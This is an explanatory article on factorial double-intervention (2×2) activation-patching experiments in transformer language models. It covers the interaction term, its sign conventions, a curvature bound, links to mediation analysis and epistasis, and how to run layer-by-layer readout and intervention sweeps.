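# Factorial double-intervention experiments for measuring where two interventions interact across the layers of a neural network

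## What is a 2×2 patching experiment?

A 2×2 patching experiment tests whether two changes made inside a neural network affect its output independently. The experimenter runs the network four times, once with neither change, once with each change alone, and once with both. The changes interact if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Repeating the measurement layer by layer can show how deep in the network the interaction arises.

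This design is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining and altering its internals. It has no settled name. Researchers combine activation patching (a standard technique in the field), mediation analysis (the study of causes that act through intermediate variables) and the much older statistics of factorial experiments.

### Alice, Bob and four runs

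Suppose a language model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then has to name the city where Alice lives. The model has to know the capitals and keep track of which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that models keep track of these pairs with tags called binding IDs. In their account, the internal vectors for "Alice" and "France" carry one tag, the vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand" carry another, and the model finds Alice's country by looking for the tag that matches hers.

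To test this, they needed to change only the tags. They took the vectors at the second country in one prompt, subtracted the vectors at the first country in another, and averaged over many prompts. Averaging removed whatever was specific to particular countries and left the difference between the two tags. Adding that difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" swaps the countries' tags without changing the countries themselves. The same method works for the names.

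The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30b, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, on questions about the first person. An answer counts as correct if it matches the pairing stated in the prompt.

| | Countries' tags as they were | Countries' tags exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Names' tags as they were** | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| **Names' tags exchanged** | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Either exchange alone lowers accuracy by 0.99. If these effects were additive, both exchanges together would lower it by 1.98, but they lower it by only 0.02. Part of the mismatch arises because accuracy cannot fall below zero, but that limit cannot explain why an exchange that ruins the answer by itself restores it when the other exchange is also made. The tag hypothesis can explain this, because exchanging one set of tags makes Alice's tag match Thailand's, and exchanging both makes it match France's again. Accuracies were nearly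 the same for questions about the second person (1.00, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.99). When Feng and Steinhardt used random vectors in place of the tag differences, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above in every cell, so merely disturbing the vectors does not produce the pattern.

### The parts of a transformer

LLaMA and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers then revises the vector at each position. GPT-2 small, an early model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32.

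Each layer adds to the vector at each position, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the original token embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that read from the stream and add their output to it: attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention has several heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the current and earlier positions into the current one. The MLP is a small network of nonlinear units that works on one position at a time. Before either part reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector by a factor calculated from the vector itself.

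After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A further step converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters often summarize the result as a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure more than the alternatives, partly because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream.

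Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, two changes written into it cannot affect each other until an attention head, MLP or normalization step takes both as input and processes them nonlinearly. If everything downstream were linear, the effect of making both changes would always equal the sum of their separate effects.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a network with its value from another run, and lets the rest of the network recompute. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

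1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run's output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the chosen activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Zhang and Nanda divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 full recovery. The experimenter then repeats the third run for other layers, positions or components. Patching can only detect the effects of differences between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can test.

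The steps above describe denoising, in which the experimenter patches clean values into a corrupted run and looks for patches that restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter patches corrupted values into a clean run and looks for patches that break the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two methods are not symmetric. In the circuit, a component C produces the right answer only if both A and B are clean (an AND gate) or, in a second version, if at least one of them is (an OR gate).

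| A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Noising one component at a time means starting from the top row and measuring the two middle rows. Both components then appear to matter in the AND circuit, and neither appears to matter in the OR circuit. Denoising one component at a time starts from the bottom row and uses the same middle rows, but gives the opposite result for each circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend noising for AND structures and denoising for OR structures. Following this advice requires knowing the structure in advance, which is unnecessary if all four rows are measured.

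In a real network, a noising experiment runs everything outside A and B on the clean prompt, while a denoising experiment runs it on the corrupted prompt. The two experiments can therefore give different values for the four cells.

### Why four cells

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces factorial experiments back to at least the 1840s at Rothamsted, the English agricultural research station. The term "factorial design" dates from 1935, when Ronald Fisher and then Frank Yates used it in print. The vocabulary of factorial experiments applies to patching almost unchanged. A factor is something the experimenter varies, and its levels are the settings it can take. In a 2×2 design, each of two factors is either off (0) or on (1), which gives four cells with outputs Y00, Y10, Y01 and Y11. A simple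 effect is the effect of one factor with the other held fixed, such as Y10 − Y00. The main effect of a factor is the average of its two simple effects, and an interaction is present when those two differ. The usual measure of the interaction is I = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00, which is 1.96 for Alice.

Fisher objected that experiments that vary one factor at a time throw "no light whatever" on interactions. This is because Y00, Y10 and Y01 place no constraint on Y11. If Feng and Steinhardt had stopped after three runs, they would have had 0.99, 0.00 and 0.00. One would expect the same results if each exchange destroyed the model's ability to answer, but in that case making both exchanges would also have given a value near zero. Only the fourth run can distinguish that explanation from matching tags.

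*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a later experiment on the same kind of task, which intervenes at the question instead of in the context. The experiment subtracts the average vector for one tag, adds the average vector for the other, and counts how often the answer flips to the other entity's attribute. This is a good test of whether the tag at the question matters. But by itself it has only two cells, with and without the intervention, so it cannot show whether also exchanging the countries' tags would flip the answer back.

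The same four cells can also be used to estimate two separate effects with fewer patients. In the ISIS-2 trial, which Walwyn and colleagues describe, 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The investigators assumed that the drugs did not interact, which let them use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. A patching experiment has less need for this saving because an extra run takes little compute, and it can't assume there is no interaction because the experiment is meant to measure it.

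*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how far off one-at-a-time results can be in GPT-2 small. The model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues separately noised those 26 heads, the other 118, and all 144, taking the corrupted values from prompts in which no name repeats.

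| Heads noised | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The 26 in the circuit | −4.75 |
| The other 118 | −1.44 |
| All 144 | −3.68 |

The two separate drops in logit difference sum to 6.19, but noising all the heads lowers it by only 3.68, which is less than noising the circuit alone. The other heads push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact but towards the wrong one when it is noised, so noising them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1. Noising all the heads did less damage than noising the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result is not an artifact of averaging. The interaction is about +2.5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report it as −2.52 because they count a fall in the output as a positive effect. A logit difference can fall below zero, so the concern about the scale in Alice's table does not apply here.

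### At what depth do the changes meet?

Neither experiment locates its interaction, because Feng and Steinhardt altered the vectors at a token in every layer at once, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised heads throughout the network. Their tables show only that two changes interact somewhere between the intervention and the output. The layerwise version of the experiment measures the depth at which two changes stop having independent effects.

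The answer depends on whether the experimenter edits the input or overwrites an activation. An edit to the input, such as a different name in the prompt, enters at the bottom of the network and spreads through attention to later positions, so every layer can combine it with a second edit. Overwriting an activation at a chosen layer and position leaves the tokens unchanged. This allows changes that no edit of the text can make, such as moving Alice's tag without changing her name. However, the earlier layers don't process the change, and the overwrite may put the network into a state that no text would produce.

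*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports patches at three token positions, singly, in pairs and all together, which makes eight cells instead of four when the unpatched run is included. Two of the positions hold different words in the two prompts, so patching them in an early layer is close to swapping the words. The third holds the same word in both prompts, so a patch there transfers only the contextual information in that word's vector, which a word swap could not do.

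Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used both kinds of change in turn. Their prompts say that a conference runs between two months, such as January and March, and that this is the same length of time as between May and a month the model must supply (July). They varied the three given months independently, giving 1,728 combinations, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At every layer they split the vector into parts that depend on one month alone, on a particular pair of months, or on all three jointly. This split extends the 2×2 contrast to three factors with twelve levels each. Around layers 17 and 18, the three-way part grew sharply and began to align with the correct answer.

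So far they had only edited inputs and read activations, which can show that a joint representation exists but not that the model uses it. They therefore subtracted one part at a time from the stream and let the model finish. Removing the part that depends jointly on January and March did the most damage around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way part did its damage in later layers. Removing the parts for the other two pairs of months barely changed the model's accuracy, even though those parts were also strongly organized by the number of months between the members of each pair.

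## How is the interaction term defined, and when is it zero?

The interaction term I = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 is a difference of differences. Grouping the cells by the second factor gives

I = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00),

which is the effect of the first intervention when the second is on, minus its effect when the second is off. Grouping by the first factor gives

I = (Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00),

which is the same comparison with the roles exchanged. Each intervention therefore changes the other's effect by the same amount, and I cannot show which of them is acting on the other.

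If the interventions had independent effects, the run with both would give Y10 + Y01 − Y00. I is also the error of this additive prediction, Y11 minus the predicted value. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, makes the same prediction in logits and measures the divergence between the predicted next-token distribution and the merged model's. A divergence is never negative, so it gives the size of the error but not its sign.

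### Halved interactions and flipped signs

Textbooks on experimental design often report half of I. *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines every factorial effect as the average of half the cells minus the average of the other half. For the interaction in a 2×2 design, one half contains the cells where the factors have the same level and the other contains the cells where they differ, so the interaction effect is (Y11 + Y00)/2 − (Y10 + Y01)/2, which is I/2.

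Regression can halve the reported interaction a second time. Purdue University's course notes *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs* analyse an experiment on cutting notches in circuit boards. The average measurement was 16.1 with bit size and cutting speed both low, 24.0 with only bit size high, 14.9 with only speed high and 40.3 with both high. I is 17.4, the interaction effect in the notes is 8.7, and the regression coefficient is 4.4. The coefficient is smaller because the regression codes the levels as −1 and +1, so each factor moves by two units instead of one. With levels coded 0 and 1, as in one of the analyses in Rocke's (2026) *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, the coefficient is I itself. Published interactions for identical data can therefore differ by a factor of two or four.

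The sign of I depends on which level of each factor the experimenter calls "on". Exchanging the labels of the first factor swaps Y10 with Y00 and Y11 with Y01, so the formula becomes Y01 − Y00 − Y11 + Y10, which is −I. Exchanging the labels of the second factor as well restores I. The value of I therefore does not depend on whether "on" means clean or corrupted, provided that it means the same for both factors and the four runs do not change.

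Reversing the sign of the output also reverses the sign of I. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define xINT for interactions between patched components and treat a fall in the output as positive, so xINT = −I. Their other interaction measure, INT, has the same sign as I.

### Sums, products and logic gates

The first four rows of this table use factors that take the values 0 and 1. In the last row, x changes from 2 to 5 and y from 3 to 7.

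| Output | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x AND y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| x OR y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x XOR y (exactly one is 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| x × y | 6 | 15 | 14 | 35 | +12 |

For a product, I is the change in x times the change in y, which is 3 × 4 in the last row. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) points out that attention multiplies activations together, so intervening on the multiplied values produces this kind of term. Methods that estimate each intervention's effect from a gradient in the unmodified model miss it. In the last row, the gradient with respect to x is initially 3, which correctly predicts that changing x alone adds 9. After y has changed to 7, the gradient is 7, and the same change in x adds 21. To account for this, the paper applies the strongest intervention first and then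 recalculates the gradients in the modified model.

XOR has the largest interaction of the three gates because each input's effect reverses when the other changes. If the output always lies between 0 and 1, every simple effect lies between −1 and 1, so two simple effects can differ by more than 1 only if they have opposite signs. The interaction of 1.96 in the Alice and Bob experiment is therefore enough to show a reversal. It is positive, whereas XOR's is negative, because the model answers correctly when the tags match, while XOR is 1 when its inputs differ.

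### Redundancy and dependence

Suppose that a higher output means better performance, and that each intervention ablates a component (removes its normal contribution). If performance depends on having both components, as in an AND gate, ablating either one causes the full loss, and ablating the other as well causes no further loss. The joint loss is then smaller than the sum of the separate losses, so I is positive. If either component is enough, as in an OR gate, performance drops only when both are ablated, so I is negative.

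MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give an everyday example of redundancy in a blog post. A classifier that recognizes French will still recognize a long French sentence if you replace any single word with an English one, but not if you replace every word. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, an AND structure in a transformer can be a later attention head that depends on an earlier one, and an OR structure can be parallel components that back each other up.

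Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interaction terms of both signs in a small group of MLPs in GPT-2 small. The prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 32. The measured output is the average logit of the two-digit endings above 32 minus the average logit of those 32 or below. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output at each position with its average over prompts in which the starting year ends in 01.

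Ablating MLP1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, which sum to 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107. In changes from the intact model,

I = −1.107 − (−0.374) − (−0.517) = −0.216.

The paper reports this as an xINT of +0.216. MLP2 contributes 0.517 when MLP1 is intact and 0.733 when MLP1 is ablated, so measuring the two MLPs one at a time understates their combined effect. The table lists all six pairs, converted to the sign convention of I. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.021 on either side of the estimates.

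| Pair | I |
|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | +0.286 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | +0.391 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | +0.361 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | −0.216 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | +0.039 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | −0.134 |

Earlier work on this circuit described the MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A chain alone would make every interaction positive, because ablating an early MLP removes part of the later ones' input. The two negative values suggest that MLP2 also partly duplicates what MLP1 and MLP3 do. All six signs stayed the same when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in values from the 01 version of each prompt instead of the average.

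### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved which property of the network determines the size of I. They state the result for a single component and the signals that bypass it, but the derivation works for any two vectors added to the residual stream at the same point.

Call the added vectors δ₁ and δ₂. If the stream is at z with neither vector added, the four runs put it at z, z + δ₁, z + δ₂ and z + δ₁ + δ₂, which are the corners of a parallelogram. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the network computes from the stream to the measured output. Then define

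g(s, t) = Ψ(z + sδ₁ + tδ₂),

where s and t run from 0 to 1 and set the strength of each intervention. The four cells are g(0, 0), g(1, 0), g(0, 1) and g(1, 1).

With the second intervention held at strength t, the effect of the first is the integral of its slope:

g(1, t) − g(0, t) = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂s ds.

I is this effect at t = 1 minus the same effect at t = 0. Writing that difference as an integral over t gives

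I = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt.

By the chain rule, the second derivative inside the integral is δ₁ᵀ∇²Ψδ₂, where ∇²Ψ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of Ψ. The vectors δ₁ and δ₂ are constant, so they come outside the integral:

I = δ₁ᵀ H̄ δ₂,

where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram.

This is mixed curvature, which measures how the slope in one direction changes as the stream moves in the other. A function can curve strongly in each direction separately and still have no interaction, as x² + y² does. The identity also limits the size of the interaction:

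|I| ≤ ‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖ × the maximum of ‖∇²Ψ‖ over the parallelogram.

Here ‖δ₁‖ and ‖δ₂‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and ‖∇²Ψ‖ is the largest absolute value of the second derivative along any unit direction.

Because the bound contains the product of the two lengths, weak interventions tend to look additive. In the multiplication example, halving both changes reduces I from 12 to 3, while the effect of changing x alone falls only from 9 to 4.5. An experimenter who finds no interaction with small perturbations may therefore find a substantial interaction with large ones.

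The derivation needs Ψ to have continuous second derivatives. This holds for softmax, normalization and the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU, but not for ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate and has I = 1. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so all of the interaction comes from the kink at zero.

### When is it zero?

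Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for I to be zero, neither of which requires Ψ to be smooth. One is that δ₁ or δ₂ is zero. The four runs then form two identical pairs, so the terms of I cancel. This can happen when an experimenter patches in an activation that is the same in both prompts, so a result of zero means little until the experimenter has checked that δ₁ and δ₂ are both nonzero.

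The other condition is that Ψ is additively separable on the parallelogram, meaning that g(s, t) = f₁(s) + f₂(t) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Substituting the four corners into the formula for I makes every term cancel. Linear functions are separable, and so are nonlinear functions that process the two changes separately and add the results.

Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformer weights, produces many separable cases. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the model in 129 compiled programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. An interaction can arise in such a model only if some operation combines the patched variable with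 another quantity that differs between the two inputs, such as by comparing two counts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built from compiled models probably do not reflect the interactions in real transformers.

The interaction term I can also be zero when neither condition holds, because positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another. For example, suppose g(s, t) = s × t × (1 − t). This function is zero at all four corners, so I = 0. But switching on the first intervention raises the output by 0.25 when the second is at half strength, and has no effect when the second is fully off or fully on. Testing an intermediate strength can reveal such a case.

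The curvature identity assumes that each intervention adds a fixed vector, but many patches do not. Suppose that component A outputs 1, a later component B copies A's output, and the network returns their sum. The experimenter ablates a component by overwriting its output with 0.

| | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **A intact** | 2 | 1 |
| **A ablated** | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is 0 − 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, even though A and B are both linear. Overwriting B lowers the output by 1 when A is intact, but has no effect when A is already ablated, because B is then copying a zero. If the experimenter subtracted 1 from B's output instead of overwriting it, the joint run would give −1 and the interaction would be zero. The interaction term I therefore combines any nonlinearity in the network with the effect of one intervention blocking the other when one patch overwrites something that the other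 affects.

### One component and the rest of the model

Activation patching on a single component already contains a 2×2 experiment. The first factor is which prompt, clean or corrupted, the component's activation comes from. The second is which of the two prompts the rest of the model runs on.

| | Rest on corrupted prompt | Rest on clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Component corrupted** | Y00 | Y01 |
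| **Component clean** | Y10 | Y11 |

Denoising the component measures Y10 − Y00, and noising it causes a loss of Y11 − Y01. The difference between these two effects is I:

noising effect = denoising effect + I.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive this equation from mediation analysis, in which the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect, the part of the prompt's effect that passes through the component while everything that bypasses it stays corrupted. They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect, a term Judea Pearl originally used for the denoising version. An experimenter who has run both noising and denoising has all four cells and can calculate I without another run. The two effects can differ greatly. For one attention head in GPT-2 small, denoising raises the logit difference by 2.58, but noising lowers it by only 0.29.

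The full effect of changing the prompt, Y11 − Y00, is also the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect Y01 − Y00, and I. These three terms are 0, 0 and 1 in an AND gate, and 1, 1 and −1 in an OR gate. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's medical example of an AND gate, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the whole benefit comes from the interaction.

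Mediation analysts call I the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for I, as part of a four-way decomposition that also contains a "reference interaction". The reference interaction depends on a fixed reference value that the analyst chooses for the mediator, and it is zero when that value equals the mediator's baseline value. This is the case in patching, where the corrupted activation is both the reference value and the baseline value.

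The curvature bound explains why I was small enough to ignore in some earlier patching work. In a 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues changed a single pronoun from "she" to "he" and found the noising and denoising effects were nearly equal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the prompts. Swapping one pronoun moves the component and the rest of the model only slightly, so the product of the two distances is small.

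### Why the sign does not identify the mechanism

A positive I can mean that the model needs two components together, but other arrangements also produce one. Suppose either of two components can suppress the right answer by itself. The output is 1 when both are absent and 0 otherwise, so I = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. These components are redundant, yet they have the same interaction as an AND gate. The four cells distinguish the two cases, since an AND gate gives the right answer only when both components are present. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a related ambiguity in GPT-2 small, where two groups of heads both had positive interactions with the rest of the model but interacted in opposite directions with the same third group.

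Interactions can also come from a nonlinearity that affects everything in the network and is unrelated to the chosen pair. Suppose two interventions each add 2 to a score, which the model converts into a probability with the logistic function.

| Starting score | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

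The interventions are perfectly additive in the score, yet they seem to reinforce each other from one starting point and duplicate each other from the other. Geneticists have the same problem with epistasis, or interactions between mutations. *MoCHI*, a paper on software for analysing mutation experiments, distinguishes "global" epistasis, which arises from a general nonlinearity between genotype and trait, from "specific" epistasis, which depends on which mutations are combined. Specific epistasis can occur when two amino acids in a protein form a bond. Mutating either one breaks the bond, but the right pair of mutations restores it, much as the second exchange of tags restored the model's answer about Alice.

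An effect that shrinks and one that reverses can also give the same value of I. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in young adults and to prevent it in middle-aged adults. The value of I would be negative there, as it would if alcohol were harmful in both groups but less so in the older one. Only the simple effects distinguish the two, so a report of I should give all four cells.

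### Many values and more than two factors

A 2×2 experiment compares two values of each factor, but most activations can take many. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance applied to functions) handles this by splitting f(x, y) into a constant, a part that depends only on x, a part that depends only on y, and an interaction. The split depends on what replaces an input when the calculation leaves it out. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes three options:

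- The baseline version uses one fixed value.
- The marginal version averages over the input's overall distribution.
- The conditional version averages over the values that occur together with the inputs that remain.

With a fixed baseline, the interaction part equals I exactly for the four cells formed by the baseline and the new values. Geneticists also choose between a fixed reference and an average. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) shows that the definitions of epistasis in different fields are versions of one mathematical transform. It suggests that averaging over genetic backgrounds may be the most informative choice for describing a whole biological system. A patching experiment on one pair of prompts has a narrower aim, so a fixed baseline is the natural choice.

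MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define two averaged measures. The generalized Wick product measures the interaction at particular values x and y:

ω(x, y) = f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + 2E_ind[f] − E_joint[f].

E denotes an average. E_joint averages over X and Y drawn together, as they occur in the data, and E_ind averages over X and Y drawn independently. If X and Y are independent in the data, the last two terms reduce to a single average, and ω is the four-cell contrast averaged over all possible "off" values. The second measure, the generalized covariance, is K = E_joint[f] − E_ind[f]. It measures how much the average output depends on which values of X and Y occur together.

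A short calculation, which their paper does not include, relates both measures to I when X and Y can only be 0 or 1. Every function of two such inputs has the form

f = Y00 + (Y10 − Y00)x + (Y01 − Y00)y + Ixy,

and both measures are zero for everything except the last term. The result is K = I × Cov(X, Y), where Cov is the ordinary covariance. For the Wick product it is ω(x, y) = I × [(x − p)(y − q) − Cov(X, Y)], where p and q are the averages of X and Y. If X and Y behave like two independent fair coins, ω(1, 1) is I/4, the same quarter as in the regression with levels of −1 and +1. K is then zero however large I is. A K of zero may therefore mean only that the inputs vary independently in the data, and not that the network processes them separately.

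MacLeod and colleagues also prove that ω averages to zero over the joint distribution, so a measure of typical interaction strength has to discard the sign. In *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) average the absolute value of the four-cell contrast over many pairs of inputs and reference values. They tested this measure on networks trained to reproduce a function in which only one pair of inputs interacts. That pair accounted for 61% of the total interaction strength in a network with built-in multiplication, but only 31% in an ordinary MLP. The contrast measures the interactions a network has learned, which may not be the ones in the function it was trained on.

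With three factors, the three-way interaction is the amount by which the third factor changes the interaction of the other two. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines every higher-order effect in this way, as the difference between two effects of the order below. In Rocke's data on a chemical process with one catalyst, the yield is 60 at baseline, 72 with a higher temperature, 54 with a higher concentration and 68 with both, so I = 2. With another catalyst, the four yields are 52, 83, 45 and 80, so I = 4, and the three-way interaction is 2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more, which makes more than 67 million interaction terms for the 26 heads in their circuit. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes less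 computation, ablating the whole group and comparing the result with the sum of the single ablations. A mismatch proves that some of the components interact but doesn't show which ones, and a match can mean either that none interact or that the interactions cancel out.

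## How is the experiment run at every layer?

An experimenter can extend a 2×2 experiment across a network's layers in two ways. In a readout sweep, the experimenter keeps the interventions in place and measures the interaction in the residual stream after every layer. In an intervention sweep, the experimenter moves the interventions from layer to layer and measures the interaction at the output each time.

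The readout sweep applies the formula for I to vectors. If h00, h10, h01 and h11 are the residual-stream vectors at one position after layer ℓ in the four cells, the interaction vector is

D = h11 − h10 − h01 + h00.

Every layer and position has its own D. It is zero wherever the joint run's vector is exactly what the two single interventions predict.

### One donor for each intervention

A patch needs a donor run to supply the new activation. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe a software library for interventions and give an example that suits a 2×2 design. Their base prompt is "The capital of Spain is", and their two donor prompts are "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". In a single run of GPT-2 on the base prompt, they replace the layer-3 vector for "capital" with the first donor's vector for "language", and the vector for "Spain" with the second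 donor's vector for "Italy". "Italian" is then among the model's five most likely next tokens, although none of the prompts is about the language of Italy.

That run is the joint cell. Three more runs would complete the design, and the correct answers would be:

| | "Spain" kept | "Italy" patched in |
|---|---|---|
| **"capital" kept** | Madrid | Rome |
| **"language" patched in** | Spanish | Italian |

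Each donor prompt differs from the base prompt in only one factor. If the experimenter took the vector for "Italy" from "The language of Italy is", which changes both factors, attention could already have copied information about "language" into that vector. Patching it alone might then push the answer towards "Italian", and the experimenter would mistake a joint effect for an effect of the country alone.

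*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines patching from several donors in general terms. Each donor supplies the values for its own set of variables, and the sets must not overlap. Two patches that each replace the whole vector at the same position break this rule, and one erases the other. The experimenter can avoid the problem by subtracting the base vector from each donor's vector, then adding one or both differences to the base vector.

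Geiger and colleagues also define a recursive version, in which the donor run is itself patched. The pyvene library supports this as its "serial" mode. In the serial version of the example, Wu and colleagues patch "language" into the run about the capital of Italy, then copy the layer-10 vector at "is" from that run into the base run. "Italian" again reaches the top five. But the copied vector carries both changes, so this method can't provide the joint cell of a 2×2 experiment.

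### The readout sweep

1. Run each donor prompt and save the vector to be patched (two forward passes).
2. Run the base prompt with neither patch, with each patch alone, and with both. Save the residual stream after every layer in all four runs (four passes).
3. Calculate D at every layer and position.

This takes six forward passes, regardless of how many layers the network has. If the interventions are changes of wording instead of patches, four passes are enough because there are no donor runs. The experiment on months by Arora and colleagues was a readout sweep that used wording changes, with a larger grid of prompts.

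Plotting D against depth requires reducing each vector to a number, such as its length or its dot product with a direction of interest (for example, the direction that raises the logit of "Italian" relative to "Spanish"). Raw lengths are hard to compare across layers because the residual stream grows with depth. Arora and colleagues found that most of this growth came from the average vector, which is the same for every combination of months, so they divided the mean squared length of each interaction part by the total variance of the stream across prompts at that layer.

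### The intervention sweep

1. Run the base prompt and record Y00 (one forward pass).
2. Run each donor prompt and save the vector at its chosen position after every layer (two passes).
3. For each layer, run the base prompt with the first patch inserted after that layer, then with the second patch, then with both. Record Y10, Y01 and Y11 (three passes per layer).
4. Calculate I for each layer.

The Y00 cell contains no patch, so one run serves for every layer. A network with L layers therefore needs 3L + 3 passes, which is 39 for GPT-2 small and 99 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each patched run is identical to the base run up to the layer of the patch, so an experimenter who stores the base run's activations can start each patched run from that layer and save roughly half the computation.

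### Why the two curves differ

A toy network shows what each sweep measures. (Neither this example nor the algebra in the next part comes from a published source.) The residual stream has three entries, a, b and y, all initially 0, and y is the output. One intervention sets a to 2 and the other sets b to 3. Layer 1 adds a + b to y, layer 2 adds a × b to y, and layer 3 adds 0.5y to y.

The readout sweep makes both changes before layer 1 and follows y through the network:

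| Value of y | Neither | a only | b only | Both | D in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9 |

The intervention sweep makes the same changes to a and b at successive depths and records only the final y:

| Changes made | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9 |
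| After layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D rises at layer 2, where the network multiplies a by b. I falls to zero when the changes are made after layer 2, because no later layer uses a or b. More generally, when patches that each carry one factor's change are inserted at the same depth, D is zero immediately afterwards, so any interaction at the output must arise in a later layer.

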